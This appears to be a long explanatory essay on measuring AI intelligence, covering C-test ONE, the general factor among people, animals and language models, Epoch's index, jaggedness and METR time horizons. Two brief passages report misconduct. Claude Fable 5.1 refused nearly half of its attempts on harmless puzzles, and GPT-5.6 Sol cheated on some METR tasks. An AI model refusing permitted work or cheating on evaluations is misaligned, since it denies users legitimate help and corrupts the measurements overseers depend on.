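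This rule removes much of the examiner's taste, though the lengths still depend on the programming language. The C-test still has the main weakness of IQ tests for machines. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues point out that continuing a series is a narrow task, and that the kind of simple programs that do well on IQ tests would also do well on the C-test. A mathematically precise measure of difficulty shows how hard an item is to solve by search, but not what else a successful solver can do.

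### Language models as reference machines

The first C-test used a simple computer language that contains no facts about the world. For the 2026 version, C-test ONE, Hernández-Orallo therefore used a language model as the reference machine and English hints as the programs. A second language model invents a rule in English and produces a sequence from it, so the answer is known from the start, even if nobody could find the rule from the sequence alone.

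One item combines Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week, starting with one star, sweet, Monday, two stars, sour, Tuesday. The solver sees 13 terms, which include only four tastes (sweet, sour, salty and bitter). The next term is umami, the savoury taste that many lists count as the fifth.

To measure an item's difficulty, the procedure searches for the smallest hint, measured in bits, that lets the reference machine continue the sequence correctly. Each piece of a hint adds log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability the reference machine assigns to that piece after seeing the sequence so far. A piece with a probability of one in eight adds 3 bits. The reference machine Qwen3-14B failed on this item without a hint because it went back to "sweet" after four tastes. It failed again with "basic tastes", which is 30.8 bits, but succeeded with "5 basic tastes", which is 31.6. It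 generated 1,184 tokens (words or pieces of words) before answering, which adds log₂(1,184) = 10.2 bits. The item's difficulty is therefore 41.8 bits. This figure is an upper limit because a smaller hint might exist.

Hernández-Orallo gave the sequences to twelve language models, from the tiny Qwen2.5-1.5B to GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model had three attempts per item and had to get the next five terms exactly right. On the item about tastes, 14 of the 36 attempts were correct, and the most common mistake was to leave out umami.

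Across the 51 items that Qwen3-14B could grade, the correlation between difficulty in bits and the models' success was −0.79, so the models usually did worse on items with more bits. This is a strong result for a scale that sets difficulty without using any test-taker's score. The correlation was −0.72 with Phi-4 as the reference machine and −0.53 with the smaller Qwen3-8B, which could not grade many of the hardest items. The models' abilities on this scale also agreed well with an index that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many other benchmarks.

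These results support the theory behind Kt less than they appear to. With Qwen3-14B, counting the characters in a description of the rule gives a correlation of about −0.7. Leaving out the running time changes the correlation only from −0.79 to −0.78. Hernández-Orallo expects time to matter more in longer tasks, but his data don't show this yet. With Phi-4, however, the full measure does clearly better than counting characters.

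The test also included a few ambiguous items. One uses the last digits of the Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The sequence shown stops before any Fibonacci number exceeds 9, so the solver can't tell that only the last digit is kept. Continuing with 13 is reasonable, but it is marked wrong because the official answer has 3. Removing the three items that turned out to have a simpler reading strengthens the correlation to −0.84.

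Claude Fable 5.1 refused 100 of its 213 attempts, perhaps because its safety filters classified the odd strings as efforts to bypass them. Hernández-Orallo therefore used a version that passes refused items to another model. That other model seems to have supplied about two fifths of the answers, so the score listed for Fable is partly based on another model's work.

### How far the reference machines agree

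The three reference machines ranked the twelve models in similar orders, so the choice of machine did not matter a great deal. The correlation between the rankings was 0.99 for the two Qwen machines, 0.92 for Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, and 0.95 for Qwen3-8B and Phi-4. A few neighbouring models, such as Haiku and Flash-Lite, changed places.

The machines differed much more on single items. One sequence requires 12 bits with Qwen3-14B and 103 with Phi-4, while another requires 97 with Qwen3-14B and 12 with Phi-4. These differences largely cancel out over a whole test. Some of the agreement is also easy to achieve, because two of the twelve models are so weak that almost any test would rank them last.

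All three reference machines learned from human writing, and all three encode the fact that the days of the week form a list. The ranking stays the same when one of these machines replaces another, but it might change with a machine that had learned from something else. Hernández-Orallo suggests that other researchers could use reference machines for other languages and cultures, which would test the ranking more strictly than a second model trained mostly on English.

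Hernández-Orallo also presents bits as a ratio scale, on which one score can meaningfully be twice another. In support, he found that models' abilities under different reference machines were roughly proportional. They were about 1.46 times as high with Qwen3-8B as with Qwen3-14B, much as a length in feet is a fixed multiple of the length in metres. This improves on IQ. But while a 100-bit item has only twice as many bits as a 50-bit item, a blind search for its solution would take 2^50 times as many steps, or about a quadrillion. We could therefore call a model that solves the harder item twice as able or a quadrillion times as able, depending on whether we count bits or steps.

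### What the scale gains and what it keeps

C-test ONE's greatest practical advantage is that an item's difficulty is known before anyone tries to solve it. ARC needs human testers to show that a puzzle is solvable, and IQ tests need a norm group. With C-test ONE, a fairly weak machine can grade items that much stronger machines mostly fail. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only two of the ten hardest items in most of its attempts. Ten items are too few to show exactly where its limit is, but the scale doesn't have to stop at the level of the best human or the best current model.

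A score in bits is criterion-referenced, but the criterion is still human. An item is easy if someone steeped in human writing could describe its rule in a few predictable words. Mentioning Michelin stars takes few bits because people write about restaurants, while a rule based on the smells along a dog's usual walk would take a great many.

Culture also affects which answers count as defensible. On the item about tastes, a solver who learned that there are four basic tastes would have good reason to continue with "sweet". The test checked this alternative but ruled it out, using the same rule that allowed only one answer to a series of letters. The shortest description of the intended sequence takes 131.5 bits, and a rival counts only if it takes no more than 152.1. For Qwen3-14B, every rival took at least 165 bits.

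A recent test called SuperARC also tries to remove culture. According to Hernández-Orallo, it mostly uses strings of 0s and 1s and treats shared cultural knowledge as contamination. When its designers asked language models for the pattern behind a string, the models mostly replied with the equivalent of "print this string". Such a test can measure whether a model finds patterns in unfamiliar symbols, but it leaves out nearly everything the model has learned. Hernández-Orallo deliberately keeps cultural knowledge in his own test so that its scale means something to people. But he hasn't given the test to any people, so nobody knows yet whether a 100-bit puzzle is harder for a person than a 50-bit one.

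## Whether one general factor explains the scores

Hernández-Orallo's sequence puzzles and Epoch AI's index rank language models in much the same order. The puzzles have little in common with the ordinary benchmarks behind the index, so the agreement suggests both measure something broader than skill at one kind of question. Agreement between unlike tests is the best evidence for a single scale of intelligence. Psychologists have studied such agreement in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests rise and fall together. He proposed a single general factor, g, to explain this.

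### From a table of correlations to a factor

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores go together, with 0 for no relation. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, calculated the correlations among the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Three of the tests are enough to show how factor analysis works:

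| | Arithmetic word problems | Mathematical knowledge | US history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Mathematical knowledge | 0.80 | 1 | 0.78 |
| US history | 0.67 | 0.78 | 1 |

Factor analysis treats each score as the sum of a part that depends on a general ability and a part specific to the test. A test's loading is its correlation with the general ability. If the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. If the three loadings are *a*, *b* and *c*, then *ab* = 0.80, *ac* = 0.67 and *bc* = 0.78. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives *a*² = 0.80 × 0.67 / 0.78 = 0.69, so *a* is 0.83. In the same way, *b* is 0.97 and *c* is 0.81. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance that the general ability accounts for, and the three squares average 76%.

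Three equations with three unknowns nearly always have a solution, so the good fit doesn't yet show that one factor explains the scores. A fourth test, HellaSwag, provides a check. It involves choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and it correlates at 0.58 with the word problems and 0.61 with mathematical knowledge. Those figures imply a loading of 0.63 to 0.70 on the general factor, so its correlation with US history should be at most 0.57, but it is 0.82. HellaSwag and the history test must share something that the mathematical tests lack.

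In the full analysis, a single factor also did not fit the 12 tests well, so Ilić and Gignac had to add a narrower factor for knowledge and reading and a few links between pairs of tests. The general factor still accounted for 66% of the variance.

### What the factor describes in people

In people, the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. Independently constructed sets of tests give general factors that correlate with one another above 0.95, so the choice of set hardly matters, and the factor also predicts job performance, education and health (Krakauer, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, 2026). These findings give strong empirical support for using a single scale to compare people with one another.

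The general factor, g, describes differences within a population. A thousand exact copies of one person would all get the same scores, so there would be no correlations and no general factor, yet each copy could reason as well as the original. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* also distinguishes g, which is a feature of a sample, from a measure of how general any one agent is. Similarly, a factor that accounts for half the variance in scores does not mean that half of a person's thinking comes from a single source.

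The factor need not correspond to any one mechanism in the brain, either. In 1916 Godfrey Thomson pointed out that tests will correlate if they draw on overlapping sets of small abilities. Suppose people have 100 unrelated small abilities, and each test uses 50 of them at random. Two tests will share about 25, half of what each uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. That is close to the human figure, even though nobody in the example has a general ability. According to another theory, mutualism, abilities help one another develop, as when a child who reads well learns more arithmetic from the textbook. Krakauer therefore separates psychometric g, the statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single cause inside the mind. Almost everyone accepts that the pattern exists, but whether it has a single cause is still disputed.

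### Animals of one species

If having a nervous system were enough to produce g, individual animals that do well on one task should do well on others. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, pooled 555 correlations between animals' cognitive abilities. The average correlation was 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287), so an animal's score on one task accounts for about 3% of the variation in another, compared with 20 to 25% in people. Poirier and colleagues call this relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

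Noisy tests may explain part of the gap between the correlations for animals and people. If half the variation in animals' scores on each task came from hunger, distraction and luck, a true correlation of 0.37 would be measured as 0.185. The corrected figure of 0.37 would still be lower than the uncorrected figure for people.

In *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024) take the opposite view, defending the psychologist Christopher Chabris's proposal that cognitive tests correlate positively in virtually every species. They cite a reanalysis and extension of Poirier's data in which a general factor explained 30% of the variance, and pooled studies in which it explained 32% in mice and 55% in rats.

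Percentages like these can make a weak pattern look strong. Many of the animal studies use principal component analysis, a method closely related to factor analysis. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variance. With four unrelated tasks, this first component still captures a quarter of the variance. If every pair of tasks correlates at 0.185, it captures 39%. Poirier and colleagues preferred to report the plain correlations, partly because such methods can produce spurious results when researchers apply them incorrectly.

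The honeybee evidence is weak. Each bee did three learning tasks, either with colours or with smells, and a single factor accounted for 47% of the variance with colours and 52% with smells. But three tasks almost always fit a single factor, and the samples amounted to only about 29 and 21 bees. The loadings imply correlations of just 0.25 and 0.28 between the two tasks least related to the factor. In samples of this size, chance would produce correlations at least that far from zero about one time in five. The biologists who collected the data thought the samples were too small to reveal a general factor, and Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues call replication crucial.

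Results for other species are mixed. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports a general pattern across a set of tasks. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* describes a common factor in dogs but treats it as only a statistical construct until further studies validate it. *A Modular Mind?* reports that Herrmann and colleagues found one factor was not enough to explain the differences between individual chimpanzees.

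### Comparisons across primate species

Studies that compare whole species find much stronger correlations than studies within a species. Both findings can be right, because the strength of a correlation, and so of any general factor, depends on the population measured. Among all the pupils of a school, for example, height correlates strongly with vocabulary because older children are taller and know more words, but among thirty-year-olds the two are nearly unrelated.

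Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, combined decades of laboratory experiments on 24 genera of primates. The experiments covered nine kinds of problem, such as working food off a bent wire or choosing which of several crossed strings leads to a reward. In one experiment, seven chimpanzees did better than 16 macaques across 40 bent-wire problems. Deaner and colleagues ranked the genera within each procedure, then tested whether the rankings agreed. No genus stood out on one kind of problem, but some did better overall, and great apes significantly outperformed the other groups.

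This is a good answer to Macphail, who attributed such differences to contextual variables like the reward or the apparatus. An unsuitable apparatus might distort a genus's results on one kind of problem, but probably not on nine. A variable that affects every experiment, such as how readily apes work with human testers, could still produce the pattern. Deaner and colleagues also used only procedures in which the genera differed. Their result shows that the same genera tend to do better when there is a difference, but not how often genera tie. They call a one-dimensional ranking of animals flawed, and claim only that some primates have an advantage across many kinds of problem.

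*The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence* (Reader, Hager and Laland, 2011) used reports of natural behaviour instead of experiments. The researchers searched more than 4,000 articles for cases of primates inventing new behaviour, learning from one another, using tools and extracting hidden food, and took reports of deception from an existing collection. They corrected the counts for how much scientists had studied each species. Across 62 species, the five measures correlated at 0.51 to 0.74, and one component accounted for 65% of the variance. When they added diet breadth, the share of fruit in the diet and group size, the first component accounted for 47%, and the three added measures loaded mostly on a second component.

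A species' score on the first component also correlated with its brain volume and with learning in captivity, neither of which was among the original measures. This is strong evidence that several kinds of flexible behaviour evolved together in primates, but weaker evidence for a ladder of intelligence from lower to higher groups. Apes scored highest on average, but Old World monkeys, New World monkeys and prosimians (lemurs and their relatives) did not differ significantly from one another. High scores evolved at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes. People also excel at the five behaviours measured, and a list that included tracking by smell might have given a weaker factor.

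### Language models

The general factor among language models is stronger than the one among people. The 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used had an average correlation of 0.73. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), following an earlier analysis by Burnell and colleagues (2023), found that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Krakauer put the share at 90% for 19 models and five benchmarks.

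Part of the difference from people comes from the tests. A model doesn't get tired, so it can take much longer tests. The typical test in Ilić and Gignac's study had about 300 questions, and its scores contained very little noise. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still above the human range. The tests were also more alike than those in a human IQ battery. None involved spatial puzzles, and even in people, the verbal parts of the Wechsler tests correlate at 0.55 to 0.60. Ilić and Gignac also dropped some questions that did not correlate positively with the rest of their test, which is normal practice but favours agreement.

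Model age matters even more. A collection of models from several years resembles the school with pupils of all ages, because newer models do better at nearly everything. In Krakauer's data, release date alone accounted for 47 to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the benchmark. When he subtracted the score expected from each model's release date, the factor's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive. Among models of the same age, those unusually good at mathematics still tend to be unusually good at science questions and programming, which is the best evidence that the factor reflects more than progress over time.

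Krakauer also argues that the factor is weakening as developers specialise. It accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and for 77% among seven released in the following six months. But the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and when most models score near the top of a test, the remaining differences are largely noise, which lowers correlations. His figure for the next period is 64% on a set of four benchmarks, but it comes from only four models, too few for any statistical test.

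His evidence for trade-offs between skills is also weak. After removing the general factor, he found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and inferred that models gain some skills at the expense of others. But subtracting a factor on which five tests load equally forces the five remainders to add up to zero. When one is positive, others must be negative, so the average correlation has to be −0.25 even if no skill comes at another's expense. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated with hard science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

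### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, such as mathematics and programming. If the benchmarks measured separate skills, the correlation across categories should have been much lower. Based on this agreement, the Epoch Capabilities Index now combines 41 benchmarks into one scale of general capability.

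Its main advantage is that it can compare models that never took the same test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which resembles the one that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*, on the same scale. In the usual form of such a model, the expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))),

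where *s* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With *s* = 0.1, a model 10 points higher scores 73%, and one 10 points lower scores 27%. Suppose an old model took only an easy benchmark, a new model took only a hard one, and a third model took both. The third model's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, and this places the other two on one scale.

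Epoch AI sets the scale of its index by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. Like the Celsius scale, the index has no true zero, so a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. Epoch AI calls a value on its own "an abstract number", and it should be read using the curves Epoch AI publishes to convert it into expected benchmark scores. The formula also assumes a single dimension and would produce a ranking even if the benchmarks disagreed, so the case for the index rests on the correlations between benchmark scores.

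### A factor among models and a factor among people

Several things could produce a strong factor among models without any shared ability to reason. Developers train models on much the same internet text. A bigger budget buys more computing power and data, which improve nearly every score at once. Ilić and Gignac found that a model's number of parameters, the adjustable values in its network, correlated at 0.54 with its general factor score. Developers also work to improve their models' scores on all the popular benchmarks. Many models are variants of a few originals, so 591 models provide less evidence than 591 unrelated systems would, although Ilić and Gignac had started with 3,862 and removed most of the near-duplicates. They leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, as when a student has studied more.

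The index can still help a customer choose between two language models, because the one with better mathematics scores will probably write better code, whatever the reason. It becomes misleading when used to compare language models with people.

Correlations ignore averages. If every model's score on picture puzzles fell by 20 points, all the correlations would stay the same, and so would the factor. A weakness that all models share is therefore invisible to factor analysis. An example with two people and two models shows the consequence:

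| | Programming | Finding the way in a video game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Person 2 | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| Model 1 | 50 | 30 | 40 |
| Model 2 | 90 | 60 | 75 |

Person 2 beats Person 1 at both tasks, and Model 2 beats Model 1 at both, so a single scale works within each group, but it fails between them. Model 2 and Person 2 have the same average, but each leads by 30 points at a different task. Doubling the weight of programming would put Model 2 first. A strong factor among people and another among models do not make a common scale, even if the tests have a weaker form of measurement invariance, such as equal loadings.

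### Jagged profiles

When people call AI jagged, they mean the gap between the two groups in the table. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularised the phrase "jagged intelligence" in 2024. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2023 study of office work by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which the tasks AI could do were not the ones that people found easy.

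Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to measure jaggedness. For each task, they take the model's score, subtract the human average and divide by the human standard deviation. They cap the result at 3 in either direction so that one extreme score cannot swamp the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these numbers across tasks. A model that is equally far above or below people at everything scores 0. They illustrate the method with a mathematics competition and the first version of ARC:

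| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, relative to people | 1.99 | 2.29 |
| ARC puzzles, relative to people | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | 1.50 | 0.91 |

By this measure, the newer model is better and smoother, because it improved most where it had been weak. However, the result depends on the human baseline for each task. The mathematics baseline is a group of strong competitors, who averaged 6.24 points with a standard deviation of 3.5, while the ARC baseline is closer to the general public. Against ordinary adults, most of whom would solve almost none of the competition problems, both models would probably reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and their jaggedness would then be 2.01 and 1.27. The cap also means that a model that reached it on every task would count as perfectly smooth, even if it were barely past the cap on one task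 and a thousand times better than people at another.

Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric". People's abilities are uneven too, but the average human profile is the baseline, so it counts as smooth by definition. If language models supplied the baseline, people would look jagged, partly because they are much worse at repeating long lists of numbers. Jaggedness is thus a norm-referenced measure, and a high value shows that a mind is unlike ours, but not that it is badly organised.

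Melanie Mitchell makes the stronger claim in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) that one kind of skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. One of her examples is a problem about how many kiwis Oliver has if he picks 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of them are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, since small kiwis still count. Researchers at Apple found that irrelevant details of this kind made several models do much worse. Mitchell also cites GPT-4's results on a programming benchmark, where it did very well on problems published before its training ended and much worse on later ones.

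Mitchell's claim is compatible with Epoch AI's correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks of different kinds, because the two concern different predictions. The correlation means that if one model beats another at mathematics, it will probably also beat it at programming. Mitchell asks whether a model that solves a hard problem will also solve an easier one with different wording. Both kinds of prediction usually work for people. But a benchmark score averages over hundreds of questions, so it can rank models very reliably even when nobody could guess which questions a given model will miss.

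Her examples also come from older models, and such failures have become rarer, as the high scores on *Humanity's First Exam* show. The general point about prediction still holds, but its importance depends on how often the newest models still fail in this way.

### The dispute over intelligence-scale graphs

Some popular graphs show machine intelligence as a curve that climbs past marks for animals and then for people. *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such graphs make no sense for language models. In the author's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 401 words when asked for exactly 269, yet the same model could write computer programs and speak dozens of languages. The author could not imagine any upbringing that would produce a person with this mix of abilities.

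One of the post's examples was that Gemini could not beat the video game *Pokémon*, but it already had, and the author added a correction. One commenter gave the 269-word task to OpenAI's newly released o3, which got it right. Another thought the task unfair because models handle text in chunks that do not match words. This commenter compared it to asking a person to speak off the cuff, without counting, and stop once they had said exactly 269 words beginning with T. A third quoted Alan Turing, who wrote in 1950 that catching one machine in a mistake is a petty triumph over that machine alone.

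The author replied that it was surprising for a model as good as experts at one thing to be useless at something closely related, and that the argument had never depended on the word count being hard. Faster progress doesn't refute this, since a new model can have new gaps. But someone who relies on a list of failures has to keep replacing it, and each replacement makes the claim that the gaps are permanent less convincing.

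Other commenters pointed out that the line had never worked well for animals or people either. One was willing to bet that a chimpanzee would choose a better route through the treetops than an athletic man, and asked where on the line to put savants, or bees that can count to four or five.

The commenter who gave the most serious defence of the graphs accepted that current models are uneven, but expected machines to go from worse than people at almost everything to better at almost everything in less than five years. On a graph that covers decades, those years would be a narrow band, and one variable would describe the trend on either side of it reasonably well. The author disagreed even if the change were that fast, and predicted that AI would soon be superhuman at group theory and only moderately good at ordering pizza. Another commenter asked how long it would be before AI was vastly better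 than human experts at one thing and "merely far above them" at another.

The defence works at the two ends of the curve because one side wins nearly every comparison there, so the weights hardly matter. A cargo ship is larger than a person for the same reason. Under this defence, the vertical axis would be better labelled as the share of tasks on a stated list at which machines beat people. That share is a single number, and it can rise steadily even if machines overtake people on the tasks in an order no child would learn them. Chimpanzees have no place on this axis unless somebody tests them on the same list.

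The label matters a great deal in the middle of the curve. Suppose a machine beats the average adult at 60 tasks out of 100. The graph places it slightly above human level, next to a person who also beats the average at 60. An employer could guess fairly well how that person would do at the other 40, because she would rarely be far below average. The machine might be hopeless at half of those 40 and still have the same position on the graph.

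## Scales that use human performance as the unit

How long machines spend in the middle of that curve depends partly on the width of the human range, which depends on the unit used to measure it. *The range of human intelligence*, from the research group AI Impacts, considers two units. One is performance, or how well a mind does the tasks people care about. The other is development effort, or how much work it would take to build a machine that does equally well.

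The range of human ability often looks wide when measured by performance. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive ones. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and at least one scored 100. Other measures give a narrower range. The fastest runners are about twice as fast as mediocre ones over 100 metres and four times as fast over a mile. In 1935 David Wechsler, who later devised the Wechsler intelligence tests, compared the best and worst of every thousand people on abilities with a true zero and found that the best usually did only two or three times as well.

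The Putnam result depends heavily on the choice of problems. A score of zero means only that none of the problems was easy enough for that student. If the organisers added 100 points of school algebra that every entrant could do, the scores of 100 and 0 would become 200 and 100, and the best student would seem twice as good as the worst instead of infinitely better.

Yudkowsky placed the village idiot close to Einstein on a scale of intelligence because their brains are so alike, which suggests that little development effort separates them. AI Impacts replies that harmful mutations arise in every generation, so people would differ in ability however hard brains are to design. Breaking a random part usually makes a machine worse, but this doesn't mean the machine was easy to build. A brain-dead person's brain often has much the same structure as a living person's, yet an engineer who had built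 the brain-dead one would not be close to building a working one.

### How long the crossings took

The time machines took to pass through the human range is more direct evidence about development effort. Chess programs played at beginner level almost as soon as they could play. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), they then took about 49 years to surpass the best people and improved for another 11 years up to 2020, so they spent about four fifths of their history inside the human range. Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the same range, finishing in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). In checkers, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, and about 40 years later, in 1994, a program beat the second-highest-rated player ever.

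Programs crossed parts of the human range much faster on some tasks. AI Impacts (2020) found that they took three years to get from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. On *Jeopardy!*, they took two or three years to get from the lower end of champion level to beating the best player in 2011. Both periods began with programs already well above the bottom of the human range, and AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole range on *Jeopardy!* would have taken at least a decade.

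*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 post by Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, tries to explain the slow crossings. Alexander had found Yudkowsky's argument convincing and was surprised by the records. One of his explanations is that brains are poorly suited to chess. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her expensive gaming computer so that it runs only *Minecraft*. She needs a calculator, so she builds an extremely slow one out of blocks inside the game. If people play chess in a similarly roundabout way, the weakest may play about as badly as anyone can, so the human range would start near the bottom of the scale. But Alexander pointed out that self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst human drivers and the best, even though driving relies on abilities we evolved to have.

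He also considered that a machine might be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so that its average falls within the human range, but it still puzzled him that this should happen so often. A reader answered that people only hold contests between humans and computers where both have a chance, so nobody arranges one in compiling spreadsheets. This is a good reply, because a task on which machines crossed the human range in a week would probably not appear in anybody's list of crossings.

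Another reader suggested that early chess programs improved slowly because of their method, which was to examine every possible sequence of moves up to some depth. If a player has about 30 legal moves, looking one move further takes 30 times as much computing power. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that increase takes more than seven years. Go programs that had learned which moves to ignore improved much faster. As far as Alexander knew, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game as late as September 2015. In March 2016, one beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Decades of slow progress may therefore be better evidence of how the programs worked than of the distance between a weak player and a strong one.

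Alexander's last suggestion is that the human range really is immense. He imagines a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. He then turns to a real measure, the encephalization quotient, which compares brain size with body size and is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for people. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (five times, against three), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 units, against 2). Alexander didn't know which comparison to use, and the quotients don't determine which is right.

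Mathematics is the most striking recent case of AI crossing the human range. In 2020 GPT-3 could do some basic arithmetic. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the world's best school pupils. In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, mentions a proof obtained via Claude in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AI went from primary-school sums to helping solve a problem that had been open for 167 years in about six years, although this figure is rough because no single test covers both ends.

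### METR's time horizon

Milestones such as an Olympiad medal and a chess title have no common unit. In March 2025 Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, proposed using the time a skilled person needs for a task as the unit. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in that human time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It does not measure how long the model works, which is usually several times less than a person would need for the tasks the model completes.

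METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Two people who need 2 and 8 hours give a task length of 4 hours, the square root of 2 × 8. The model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. The curve amounts to

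*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^β,

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the task's length for a person, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6. On a 12-hour task, *h*/*t* is 1, so the odds of success are even. On a one-hour task, the odds are 12^0.6, or about 4.4 to 1, a success rate of 82%. On a 48-hour task, the success rate is 30%. An 80% success rate needs odds of 4 to 1, which the model reaches on tasks of about 1 hour and 10 minutes, about a tenth of its horizon.

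Reported horizons have risen quickly:

| Reported | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 11, 71 or over 270 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | About a working week |

Understanding AI, a newsletter, notes that the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, so its horizon depends on how those runs are counted. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* puts it at about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 if METR leaves those runs out and over 270 if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of the three values robust. By then, only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer.

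METR added much longer tasks in a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The value for GPT-6 Astra comes from Faisal's (2026) news report on that update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Faisal also gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with the figure of about seven months that Kwa and colleagues found in 2025.

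### Which tasks and whose hours

METR's tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions, and a computer can mark the answers. The mix of tasks greatly affects the estimated horizon because few of them are long. When METR (2026) excluded the tasks it had published, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Removing five research tasks caused most of the drop. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on them, and Opus 4.6 does well on similar tasks elsewhere, so it may simply be good at that kind of work.

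Models do worse where a computer can't check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two such tests from the November update. In one, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees, even though the two models named in the title led its capabilities index.

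OpenAI's record of its own research work shows much shorter horizons. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026 agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A curve of METR's form fitted to these two figures crosses 50% at a little over two hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the famous charts badly mislead people about real work. He estimates that the horizon for 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

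Part of this gap comes from the people whose working times METR uses to measure task length. These professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but they know nothing about the particular project. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Naam notes that an expert in the specific field might work up to ten times faster. If so, a task that METR rates at 40 hours would take an insider four, and most of the difference between 40 hours and two could come from the choice of people, even if the models did equally well. Naam accepts that some gap was to be expected, but calculates that at 80% success it is more than thirtyfold, which a factor of ten would not explain.

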